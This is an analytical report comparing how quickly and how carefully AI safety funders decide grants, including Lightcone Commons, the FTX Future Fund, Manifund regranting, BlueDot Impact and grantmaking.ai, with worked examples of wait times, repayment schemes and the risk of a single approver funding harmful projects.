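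With equal budgets, each funder pays $50,000 of the shared part, so the first pays $50,000 in total and the second pays $100,000. If the second funder's budget is three times as large, the totals are $25,000 and $125,000. The project gets $150,000 in both cases. Without coordination, it might have got $250,000, or nothing if each funder had waited for the other to go first.

A funder can also let evaluators make some or all of the choices, and ranks them the same way as projects. The software recalculates everyone's share whenever somebody changes an amount or a ranking, so nobody has to negotiate each grant separately.

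This removes most of the reason to wait for other donors, which Habryka had complained about in 2023. A funder could still save money by hiding its interest in a project. If the first funder in the example pretended not to want the project, the second would pay all $150,000. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, accepts that people can game the method to some extent but thinks others would notice.

The round ends only when every funder has approved their final list. If one funder changes an amount, the others may change theirs in response, and this could in theory go on indefinitely. In that case, Habryka would look for a compromise or remove a funder from the round.

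Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Lightcone can decline to pay a grant through its own nonprofit or company, and the law rules some grants out, but a funder can always send the money directly. Having no veto avoids one kind of delay. Manifund reports that after the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, the head of its operating company said the process had delayed decisions and that the company had not gone ahead with some grants its evaluators wanted. But if one evaluator persuades a funder to pay for a project, the other fourteen can only argue against it, even if they all think it would do harm.

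### Who reads an application

Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required parts: what the applicants are doing, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting. The platform provides fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable, so founders who qualify wouldn't need to find a sponsor first. Applicants in India and Russia probably won't be able to receive grants, because Habryka has found it almost impossible to send them there.

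Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives, tag it by subject, and give it several ratings of one to five stars. Evaluators also see an estimate of whether AI wrote it. They then choose which applications to read, and they don't have to attend meetings. An application doesn't need a speculation grant to be considered. Mowshowitz plans to skip projects outside his main interests by default. He expects this to relieve the strain he felt in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

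This saves time, but it gives the staff ratings more influence. If evaluators read only what interests them, they may not read any further into a project with two stars and an unfamiliar topic. A commenter asked whether the staff would be judging a project's likely impact before the evaluators saw it, and whether the staff's own criteria would influence which projects got funded. Lightcone could measure the ratings' influence by removing the stars from a random tenth of applications and comparing their funding rate with that of the rest.

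New evaluators should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at first, then 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round. Manifund counts fifteen evaluators. If the platform received 600 applications, as Lightspeed did, and the evaluators divided them without overlap, the initial 40 to 50 hours would give them 60 to 75 minutes per application, compared with a nominal 1.8 hours at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

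### Direct grantors

People who can't wait for a funding round may get money from a direct grantor, someone a funder has given a budget for immediate grants. A funder who uses Lightcone's payment services can review each of these grants personally, have Lightcone's staff go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible on the grantor's word.

If the next round funds the project, it repays the grantor. Suppose a grantor gives our founders $40,000 and the round later awards them $120,000. The first $40,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, and the founders get the other $80,000. If the round awards nothing, the founders keep the $40,000 and the grantor has $40,000 less to give.

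A grantor who is good at predicting the round can make early grants that total much more than their budget. If each project has a 75% chance of being funded in the round for at least as much as its early grant, a $40,000 grant costs the budget $10,000 on average, so a $100,000 budget could support about $400,000 of early grants over time.

But the automatic repayment never exceeds the original grant, so grantors gain nothing from finding an outstanding project unless a funder chooses to reward them. By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's formula can leave a speculator with a larger budget after one good choice. Lightcone encourages funders to top up the budgets of grantors who chose well, and to repay part of the money for projects that almost got into the round. Without those extra payments, grantors' safest strategy is to back projects that the round would fund anyway. That would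 still get those projects their money sooner, but it wouldn't help unusual projects much.

Habryka wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. He said at the launch that direct grants would be limited in the first round.

### Two to five months, or two to three weeks

At launch, Habryka planned to hold a round every three months, with applications due two months before decisions. The formula for rounds gives an average wait of 2 + 3/2 = 3.5 months, with individual waits of two to five months.

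A commenter said the range was slower than that of other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round would close applications this early, and that the average wait would later be about two months. With quarterly rounds, a two-month average would require closing applications only two weeks before the decision. But the commenter was right about the schedule in the post, under which people who missed the August 23 cutoff could expect an answer around January 23.

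Habryka then hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two to three weeks. According to Manifund, the second round has a cutoff three weeks before it closes. The table shows the effect of different cutoffs if applications arrived evenly.

| Rounds | Cutoff before decisions | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 2 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
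| Every three months | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| Monthly | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Monthly | 1 week | 1 week | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

Monthly rounds alone won't reach the target. Applicants would wait just over two weeks on average for the cutoff, so evaluators would have to decide less than a week after it to keep the average total wait within three weeks.

Evaluators may already be working nearly that fast. The second round closes in mid-December 2026, so its cutoff is around November 24. Evaluators' recommendations are due by December 1, which gives them about a week with the latest applications. Funders presumably use the other two weeks to read the recommendations and agree on final amounts, so a shorter cutoff would depend mostly on the funders.

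A week is a short time to check a new organisation. Evaluators can reuse what they know about projects from earlier rounds, but they would have to look into newcomers from scratch, and references don't always reply within days. With monthly rounds, though, an evaluator who had doubts about our founders could postpone the decision to the next round and delay them by one month instead of three, provided that the evaluator told them and didn't postpone again.

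### The first round and the next

The first round closed on August 23, 2026, and recommendations were due about two months later, around October 23, compared with five months at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund found no published results on November 1, but that day Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, announced that funders on the platform had decided to grant it $275,000. At least one decision therefore came within 70 days of the deadline, and applicants may have heard earlier. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided and published a report on the round.

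The platform expected the round to grant about $45 million in total, up from the $15 million to $25 million it expected at launch. Most funders can keep their grants private, and evaluators can choose whether to publish their rankings, so outsiders may never see every decision. It is too early to know how the projects will turn out.

With the December date, someone who missed the first deadline and applied on August 24 can now expect an answer after about 16 weeks, rather than the 22 in the original schedule.

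If our founders applied just before the November cutoff, they would get a decision in about three weeks, and they wouldn't need to find a sponsor first. Lightcone tells applicants to expect the money within a month of the decision, for a total of a little over seven weeks. Funders have up to two months to pay, though, so the money could arrive as late as mid-February. Lightcone bars funders who miss that deadline from future rounds.

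## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets for making grants, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Regrantors do much the same job as speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, except that no group of evaluators decides on their choices afterwards. The Future Fund was part of FTX's charitable foundation, and FTX collapsed in November 2022. Manifund adopted regranting in 2023 and still uses it.

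### $132 million in four months

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022, tried regranting with 20 people and expanded it in early April. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly towards the lower end. Staff presumed that a regrantor's choice was sound and checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. The fund also paid regrantors for their work, based partly on whether it later supported the projects they had found.

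Besides regranting, the fund ran an open call, and its staff made grants directly. By mid-2022 the three routes had produced 262 grants and investments, including 76 for AI worth $20 million.

| Route | Grants | Total | Decision time | The fund's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | About $31 million | Usually within 72 hours of a regrantor's recommendation | The model it was most excited about |
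| Open call | 69 | About $26 million | Roughly two weeks for a large majority | Fine, but too much work for staff |
| Staff's own grants | 25 | About $73 million | No figure | As good as expected, but hard to expand |

The 72 hours began when a regrantor submitted a recommendation, so they leave out the time the regrantor spent finding and checking the project.

The Future Fund liked regranting because it hadn't known about most of the projects regrantors funded, and because its staff spent less than half as much time per dollar as on the open call. A commenter asked whether that comparison included the regrantors' own hours. If it didn't, part of the time saved was work shifted to the regrantors.

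The fund would probably have been happy to make about 80% of these grants, by value, on its own judgment. It deferred to a regrantor on the other 20%, or roughly $6 million, despite having doubts or no clear view. In June it was too early to tell how those grants would turn out. More than half of the regrantors hadn't made any grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

The fund's best example of useful speed was its grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read his paper on the treaty banning biological weapons and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that he needed to answer, so even a careful decision would probably have been useless if it had come three weeks later. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he accepted it.

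### The two-week open call

The open call lasted three weeks and attracted more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. It aimed to decide on most of them within 14 days and roughly succeeded. About 12%, or some 200 applications, took longer, some considerably longer. These were mostly complex, large, unfamiliar or submitted close to the deadline. One applicant wrote in July that he had heard nothing since a confirmation, which came from an address that didn't accept replies.

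First reviewers scored every application out of ten. About 20% scored at least six, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or around 60 of its 69 grants. About 57% scored below four, and those nearly 1,000 applications produced a handful of grants at most. A quick first reading therefore predicted most rejections, though a low score presumably also discouraged a second look. Staff spent much of their time arguing about borderline cases, and the process took about twice as long as they had hoped. They said they would consider spending less time on such cases in future.

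The fund had also hoped to attract founders from outside effective altruism, but few applied. A commenter pointed out that three weeks is not long for someone with a full-time job to come up with a fundable project. Another knew people in both effective altruism and cryptocurrency but only heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. Leaving the call open for another two months would have had little downside for the fund and might have tested its idea properly.

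### Worries about fast spending

By May 2022, some people in effective altruism worried that funders were granting so much new money quickly without enough oversight. Nick Beckstead, who led the FTX Future Fund, agreed in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund’s approach to grantmaking* that bad decisions could waste years of people's work and affect the whole community. But he denied that staff were approving grants without thinking.

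He described several checks. A staff member or regrantor recommended each grant, and another person screened it for warning signs. If necessary, colleagues discussed legal risks, publicity and other possible harms, and technical experts gave opinions. A second staff member then had to endorse the grant before someone else gave final approval. Two people read every application to the open call, and two or more outside experts read most of the successful ones.

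That is more review than many small AI safety schemes can offer. It also addresses a slightly different worry, since the same checks in regranting were mainly meant to catch harmful projects rather than weak ones. The fund later reported that screening had stopped only a few regrants that looked harmful or inappropriate, and might have stopped some good ones too.

Applicants mostly complained about getting no feedback. One commenter doubted that a team could judge 1,700 applications well in two weeks if it couldn't say anything useful about them. The fund replied that writing to everyone would take time away from other grants. Another commenter suggested that the fund choose a reason from a prepared list, and even a defender of the fund thought this would probably be fine.

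Someone also asked whether putting "FTX" in the fund's name was a mistake, since a scandal at the company could damage effective altruism, but nobody from the fund answered.

### When the funder failed

On November 10, 2022, the Future Fund's team resigned, announcing that they could no longer process grants and that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud for misusing customers' money.

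Grantees who were still waiting for payment lost money they had planned around, and some had presumably already hired people or turned down other jobs. Grantees who had been paid risked having to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can try to recover gifts it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if it was insolvent when it made them, even when the recipients did nothing wrong. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within those two years. Effective Ventures, then the home of EA Funds, eventually agreed to pay back about $27 million. Lightcone, which FTX also sued, had been awarded $2 million by June.

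Grantees with unspent money then had to either leave it in the bank until a lawyer could give a definite answer or spend it and risk having to repay it. So a grant could be unusable for months even after it had been approved and paid.

FTX would still have failed if a committee had spent six months reviewing every application. Fast payment let more projects start before November, but it also meant that more of them held money that FTX's creditors could claim.

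A grantee should therefore also check the funder. Our two founders could ask whether the grant money is already in a charity's account or depends on a donor's future payments, and they could ask to receive the whole $120,000 at the start. They could hardly have been expected to find the fraud at FTX, which professional investors missed. Neither request would protect them from a repayment claim, for which they would need legal advice and preferably a second funder.

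Solvent donors can also withdraw promised money. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the researcher's public statements. He had already received a speculation grant, but the donors refused to pay the rest.

### From a public proposal to payment

Manifund launched a regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million to spend over six months, and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model. Its budgets have been smaller than the Future Fund's, at $50,000 to $400,000 per regrantor. The most important difference is that Manifund makes almost everything public, including the regrantors' names.

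The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private. Commenters on its update said that with a public list, regrantors might receive too many requests, new acquaintances might be friendly only because they wanted money, and applicants could tailor a proposal to one person's known opinions. But with a private list, outsiders couldn't tell if regrantors were favouring their friends. Manifund accepts the problems of a public list to reduce this risk.

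Applicants start by posting a proposal that answers a usual set of questions, as in the proposal from the group that became Timaeus, a safety research organisation. They describe the project and its goals, how they would use the money, their track record, and any other funding they have or are seeking. They must also say how the project could do harm.

A regrantor may find the proposal on the site, but often they have already been talking with the applicant elsewhere. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher and regrantor, asked the research group Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000. The regrantor offers an amount and usually posts a few sentences explaining why. Other regrantors and private donors can add to it. The project has to wait until the total reaches the applicant's stated minimum. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had an offer in July 2023 but reached his minimum only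 after a private donor contributed, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

Manifund's staff then have to approve the project. Manifund is a registered US charity, so it must make sure the money will serve a charitable purpose. It also acts as fiscal sponsor, so our founders wouldn't have to find one separately. It says it can wire the money less than three days after a decision.

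If a regrantor decides within a week, the turnaround time is therefore about ten days. But that week begins when the regrantor starts looking at the project, and a proposal can sit on the site for months before then.

### Three new organisations

Timaeus is the success that Manifund cites most often. In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues requested money for six months of research into how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They had no other funding yet, but had also applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had taken up another regrantor's offer to add 10% to his contribution, and the project had $112,000. Four regrantors eventually gave $143,200. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about him that the proposal didn't contain, according to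 Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*

Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats the early grant like an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,200 would be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget up to then.

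The answer depends heavily on the 20%. If Timaeus deserved credit for only 10%, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, less than the budget. The calculation also measures success by money raised from another funder, who could have been wrong. Timaeus raised more than three-quarters of its 2023 money elsewhere. Lightspeed was due to answer applicants in early August, so without Manifund the work might have started only a few weeks later. In Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund claims only that its regrantors were the first funders, not the largest.

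Regranting played a smaller role in funding Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 and tests whether AI models deceive people. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June. Manifund's regrantors followed in the summer with $310,000, which later rose to $335,000. By then Apollo had about $2 million from other funders, so the slower funders had given first. Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting than some of its others.

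Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney, grew through a series of grants from one regrantor, Joel Becker. The grant dates come from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of regrants.

| Date | Grant from Becker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $32,000 | Three months to move into AI safety research |
| January 2026 | $41,000 | Research on AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks |
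| April 2026 | $150,000, in two payments | Keeping the new organisation running |

Becker had asked the founder to post the first proposal. The early work on how AI systems choose attacks produced nothing publishable, but the founder then used a method from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, to study cyberattacks. Lyptus had run out of money by the time that work appeared in April 2026. Becker's last grant covered a shortfall from the earlier project and gave the team time to register as a charity and apply to larger funders.

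Becker risked only $32,000 before he had seen any work, and he had seen a published study before giving the largest sum. Our founders could likewise ask for a small grant first and a larger one after publishing results. Becker works at METR, so he was well placed to judge a study based on METR's methods, but he may have been more inclined than an outsider to think it important. He wrote that colleagues had strongly influenced his decision, which is some check on that bias. No other regrantor contributed to the $150,000.

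The public record gives the month of each grant but not of each application, so it can't show how long these applicants waited.

### Speed as a principle

Austin Chen argues that a quick answer can determine whether a new project happens, because founders need one before they leave a job or make a first hire. An early yes also lets them start sooner. Chen has been an applicant himself, and Manifund has described funding projects fast as one of its core principles. His argument is strongest for someone like Leach, who had another offer about to expire, and weaker for founders who would keep working anyway.

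Manifund also argues in *Regranting in 2026* that many people know of one or two excellent projects that a foundation hasn't heard of, so their first $100,000 of grants may do more good than a professional's last $100,000. The Future Fund's experience supports this, since most of its regrants were new to its staff. One Manifund regrantor was less sure that this applied to him. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he counted only one grant that came from asking his network and one from private knowledge.

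Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor who supported both Timaeus and Apollo, now runs the Falcon Fund with Manifund's help. He and Chen announced it in *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (2026) as an animal welfare fund with a special interest in how advanced AI will affect animals, so our founders' tool would probably fall outside its main purpose. The fund offers $25,000 to $150,000 and promises a decision in under a week. Abramovitch decides alone, so he doesn't need to arrange meetings or reach agreement with others.

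The Falcon Fund opened in April 2026 and had made five grants, about one a month, totaling $140,000 when it renewed its call on September 29. Abramovitch may well decide within a week on the projects he likes, but we can't tell from these figures how quickly other applicants got an answer. The fund had hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May, and the new call offered $500,000, so a lack of money may have limited it more than a lack of good projects.

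The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund applies the same idea on a larger scale. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with money from several donors. It has about one full-time employee and reports making more than 150 grants since September 2023, or nearly one a week. Manifund has published two different estimates of the fund's giving in 2026, $25 million and $40 million.

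*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by someone who has helped several projects raise money, praises the fund's speed and responsiveness. The reviewer's main reservation is that the fund concentrates on emergency funding, so projects have to find continuing support elsewhere. The fund also has no application form. Manifund suggests posting a proposal on its site and hoping that Zhang sees it. A founder who knows Zhang might have money within days, but other founders have no obvious way to start the process.

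### What applicants can't count on

The same reviewer had a mixed opinion of Manifund. At most funds, somebody who can approve a grant will eventually read the application, but on Manifund perhaps nobody with a budget will, and the site doesn't make this clear. The reviewer estimated by eye that about two-thirds of the open proposals had no funding and around half of the rest had only part of what they needed.

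Someone on Manifund's side replied that anyone could see from the home page how hard it was to get funded, and that the standard for a large grant was similar to other funders'. This is fair, but an applicant would learn more from a figure for closed proposals. The reviewer also suggested regularly sending each regrantor a selection of proposals that matched their interests. This would take little effort and would at least make it more likely that the right person saw each proposal.

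Many regrantors are inactive. In the cycle that began in April 2025, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants worth $2 million. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, made 38 of them and Chen made 30, while one regrantor made a single grant of $100 and another made two of $50. Manifund admitted in its reply that regrantors were less active than it would like, and that many grants had gone out in the last months of the year. An applicant in spring wouldn't know that waiting until autumn might improve their chances.

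Our founders would also be asking for an unusually large sum. More than half of the 146 grants were below $10,000, and only three projects (Forethought, Lightcone and Lyptus) received $120,000 or more from regrantors in that cycle. Becker already knew Lyptus's work.

The reviewer also thought the regrantors' judgment was uneven, and objected to two of them because their views or business plans seemed likely to make AI more dangerous. Manifund's side replied that people should judge regrantors by their grants. One of the two had made a single grant, which Manifund's side considered good, and the other hadn't made any. But an empty record isn't much reassurance, because a regrantor with a budget can still make a bad grant later.

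Lastly, public proposals give applicants no privacy. Founders who are still employed might not want their managers to read that they plan to leave. Lyptus had to announce that it was out of money where potential employees and competitors could see it. Applicants may also leave out the information that matters most for safety. Asked about possible harm, Hoogland's group said its research might speed up AI development but declined to explain how in public. A private application could have included the explanation.

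However, a grantmaker who explains a choice in public may save the next funder some of the work. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* describes how Nanda gave $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research, Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest.

### Twenty people who can each say yes

Letting many people act alone creates a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act without the others' agreement, the most optimistic member in effect makes the decision. A project that nearly everyone considers harmful can still get funded, and the risk grows with the size of the group even if each member is careful. Ryan Carey raised this danger in a comment on the Future Fund's update, arguing that a public list of regrantors would help applicants find the one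 willing to back a harmful project.

Suppose a harmful project asks 20 regrantors for money, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. So the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

With 100 regrantors, as at the Future Fund, the chance would be 87%. Manifund proposed 35 regrantors in its more ambitious plan for 2026, which would make the chance 51%. These figures assume that every regrantor considers the project and that their mistakes are independent. In practice, many regrantors wouldn't look at the project, and people who share friends and opinions tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower.

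The same arithmetic applies to good projects that most people overlook. If each of 20 regrantors has a 5% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent project, the chance that at least one supports it is 64%. A rule that makes harmful grants less likely will usually also block some of these good projects. In the table, the hypothetical platform veto stops three in four harmful projects but also one in ten good ones.

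| Rule | Harmful project gets funded | Unusual good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 can approve | 33% | 64% |
| Two of 20 must approve | 6% | 26% |
| Any one of 20, with a platform veto | 8% | 58% |

On these numbers, the veto does nearly as much good as a second signature and loses far fewer good projects. Only one extra person has to look at each grant, so it might add a day or two. The Future Fund's screening worked like this and still usually finished within 72 hours.

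A veto's value depends on the judgment of the person who holds it. When Abramovitch and Chen announced the Falcon Fund, they mentioned that Abramovitch had made an early investment in Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. A commenter objected that this didn't belong in a list of AI safety achievements. Abramovitch replied that Mechanize had no trouble raising money and that he had only taken another investor's place. Chen thought the company was good for the world, or at least neutral. Manifund had no say in this private investment, but the exchange shows that the people running a platform may not see the harm that their critics see.

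Public comments bring in more opinions, and Manifund has let users vote individual grants up or down. This feedback can prevent a mistake only if it arrives before the grant is paid. A regrantor could decide on small grants immediately but post larger ones publicly for three days before paying, which would still keep the turnaround time under two weeks.

Shared notes would also help, especially about refusals. Regrantors explain why they fund a project but have little reason to explain why they don't. If 19 regrantors have privately turned down our founders because of a serious flaw in the plan, the twentieth sees only a proposal without any offers and can't tell it from one that nobody has read. A short private note from each person who declined would warn the twentieth without embarrassing the applicants.

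The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried a more formal version in 2026. Manifund reports that the company running the fund's grant process asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose effects were in dispute. They could respond positively, respond negatively or abstain, but they couldn't block a grant. Because the panel considers only disputed cases, most applicants don't have to wait for it. However, someone first has to notice that a grant is controversial, which is harder when one person approves it within a week.

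## BlueDot Impact and small grants decided in days

People who want a grant of a few thousand dollars can apply directly to BlueDot Impact, without finding a regrantor who likes their idea. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, as of late November 2026 the scheme offered up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity. The form takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average, not including the time to pay. Successful applicants then submit a claim, and BlueDot pays the whole grant at once after any necessary checks. The acceptance email gives the expected payment timing.

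Grantees need written approval for any major change of plan and must send a short report within 60 days of finishing. There are more than 20 countries, including China, India and Russia, that BlueDot can't send money to.

### From refunded expenses to $4.3 million

BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* began in 2024 as a way to refund expenses. People taking or teaching its courses could claim for things like computing power, research papers or conference tickets, usually between £50 and £1,000. Staff tried to answer requests within two working days. Participants then spent their own money, and BlueDot repaid most claims within five working days.

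By early 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 grants, mostly to people from its courses who were doing technical research. It then raised the maximum to $10,000 and began funding more events and other work that brings people into the field. Opportunities for Youth's *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026), a listing for applicants, gives slightly higher totals in April.

| Date | Grants | Total | Average grant |
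|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 77 | Over $50,000 | About $650 |
| April 22, 2026 | Over 88 | Over $91,000 | About $1,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,362 | $4.3 million | About $3,200 |

If the April figures were up to date, BlueDot made about 41 grants a week over the next seven months. If the growth was spread evenly over the whole year, it made about 27 a week. Both rates are higher than the application rate that overwhelmed the Long-Term Future Fund. BlueDot's totals leave out rejections, so they don't show how hard it is to get a grant.

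BlueDot also now covers time and living costs, whereas in 2024 it usually refused to pay for people's time. A receipt can prove that someone rented a computer, but it is much harder to prove that someone spent a month thinking about a research question. Reimbursement also let BlueDot keep any money people didn't spend, but it didn't help anyone who couldn't afford to pay first. The lump sum solves that problem.

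### What BlueDot relies on instead of a long review

The low maximum limits what BlueDot can lose on any one grant, but many small mistakes can add up. If a fifth of the Rapid Grants money had gone to worthless projects, BlueDot would have lost about $860,000, enough for seven grants of the size our two founders want.

BlueDot also knows many applicants already. Someone who has taught a participant for several weeks has seen how they work, whereas a stranger would need references or an interview. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes an earlier version of the scheme, which served one course. Applicants needed a link to AI safety, ideas for their first experiments and a rough cost, and their course facilitator could help them test the plan before they applied. BlueDot suggested running small experiments on a free Google service while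 they waited, so a slow answer wouldn't have stopped the work.

People outside BlueDot's courses can apply, but course members and people active in the field are more likely to get a grant. Favoring them makes sensible use of what the staff know, though the staff probably take longer to find good people without connections as a result. As the number of grants grows, the staff may personally know a smaller share of applicants.

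In early 2026, BlueDot looked for work already under way, a specific cost that was holding it back, and a reason to think the work mattered. It said it might also arrange a quick call for requests above $5,000. By November it wanted a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant could make progress, and a clear role for the money. It also welcomed people who wanted time to begin something new. Judging whether someone will use that time well is harder than checking a specific cost, which takes a few minutes, and depends more on knowing the person.

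### Larger grants take two to four weeks

BlueDot has three other types of grant, each from $20,000 to $200,000. The figures come from BlueDot Impact's *Grants* and *Career Transition Grants*, and the averages are the totals divided by the number of grants.

| Grant | Purpose | Decision time | Grants made | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Small projects, events, travel or time to explore | About 5 days | 1,362 | $3,200 |
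| Career Transition | Moving into the field full-time | About 2 weeks | 84 | $63,000 |
| Media | Journalism and other media work | About 4 weeks | 11 | $73,000 |
| Seed | Starting a project or organisation | About 4 weeks | 19 | $79,000 |

Grant size explains only part of the difference, since a Seed Grant takes twice as long to decide as a Career Transition Grant in the same size range. For a career grant, BlueDot mostly judges one person and a plan it expects to change. A new organisation also needs founders who work well together and a plan that still makes sense once other people join.

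For career grants, staff first check whether another type of grant would suit the applicant better. If the application is promising, they may read a work sample, ask a question, or contact an expert or a reference, but only if what they learn could change their decision, a rule most funders could copy. They then interview selected applicants.

BlueDot does much of its checking after it has awarded a career grant. Grantees send brief weekly updates and have regular conversations about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Anyone who finds a full-time job during the grant has to return the remaining money. BlueDot supervises grantees much more closely than Coefficient Giving does, which makes a two-week decision less risky. But the supervision takes staff time, and some researchers may find weekly reports a nuisance.

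A Seed Grant, which pays for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project, would suit our founders. They could expect an answer in about a month, compared with up to three months for Coefficient Giving's open calls. However, BlueDot had made only 19 Seed Grants, and $120,000 is about 50% more than the average one.

BlueDot also runs Incubator Week, described in BlueDot Impact's *Programs*. Pairs of possible co-founders spend five days in San Francisco, with all expenses paid and up to $200,000 in funding available. By the end, they should have a better idea of whether they want to work together, and BlueDot has probably learned things about them that it couldn't get from a form. The founders could attend before quitting their jobs, if they could get the week off.

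### A public round with three reviewers

In its $1 million round, grantmaking.ai tried to make somewhat larger grants nearly as quickly. Brooks (2026) announced the round on June 29 in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi provided the money, and Manifund regrantors Ryan Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Gavin Leech reviewed the applications. People who applied by July 13 were guaranteed priority review, and the organisers aimed to make every decision by July 28. Applicants would then have waited at most 15 days if they applied on the priority deadline, or 29 if they applied on the first day.

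According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, applicants didn't need a legal entity, and Manifund handled the payments. Grantees had to post short public updates every quarter.

The organisers set aside $100,000 of the $1 million for regranting by the people who wrote the best comments on applications. If each grant were $27,500, the middle of the range, the remaining $900,000 would fund about 33 projects, or 6% of the 581 applications. The first screening left 438 applications. If the reviewers had divided these equally and done all the work between July 13 and July 28, each would have had to judge nearly ten a day alongside other jobs. They could reduce this load by starting earlier, since the organisers made decisions as they went, but it would rise again if two reviewers read the same application.

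Public comments were supposed to help with this. One commenter warned that reviewers might put too much weight on the first few comments or on familiar names, and suggested that they write down their own views before reading anyone else's. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. This was probably a mistake, because reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence that a project is good once they have seen each other's scores, and hiding the scores until everyone had finished would have added almost no time.

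The team wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that it hoped to expand to giving away about $1 million a month, without fixed rounds, if the first round went well.

### Ten thousand dollars from one person

Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, set up an even simpler scheme in 2026. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he offers $10,000 grants, mainly for alignment research, and accepts applications at any time. He asked Austin Chen for practical help, sent him a draft to review, and launched the scheme the same day. He had made ten grants by the time Manifund described it. Gao wants unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.

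Because every grant is the same size, Gao avoids the arguments over amounts that took up time at the Long-Term Future Fund. But a fixed sum will be too much for some projects and too little for others, and the scheme depends heavily on Gao's taste. The scheme had spent only $100,000 at that point, so mistakes would have cost little.

### What 656 applications were like to judge

The blogger Scott Alexander found small grants much harder to judge than he had expected. His Astral Codex Ten post *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes the first round of ACX Grants, which raised $1.5 million and drew 656 applications on many subjects. One applicant wanted $60,000 to look for antibiotics with computer simulations, and another wanted the same amount to study gender norms across cultures. People told Alexander to reply within a month or two, which wasn't long enough to investigate even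 the antibiotics proposal properly.

He recruited specialists. Five people scored the biology proposals, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Alexander's own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. If 0.55 is the average correlation between any two specialists, we can estimate how much more reliable a group would be. For *k* reviewers whose scores correlate at *r*, the average score should correlate with that of another, similar group at

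*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula gives 0.71 for two reviewers, 0.79 for three and 0.86 for five. The second reviewer therefore improves consistency more than any later one, and adds little to the applicant's wait if both review at the same time. The formula assumes that reviewers score independently, which is another reason to hide their scores from one another.

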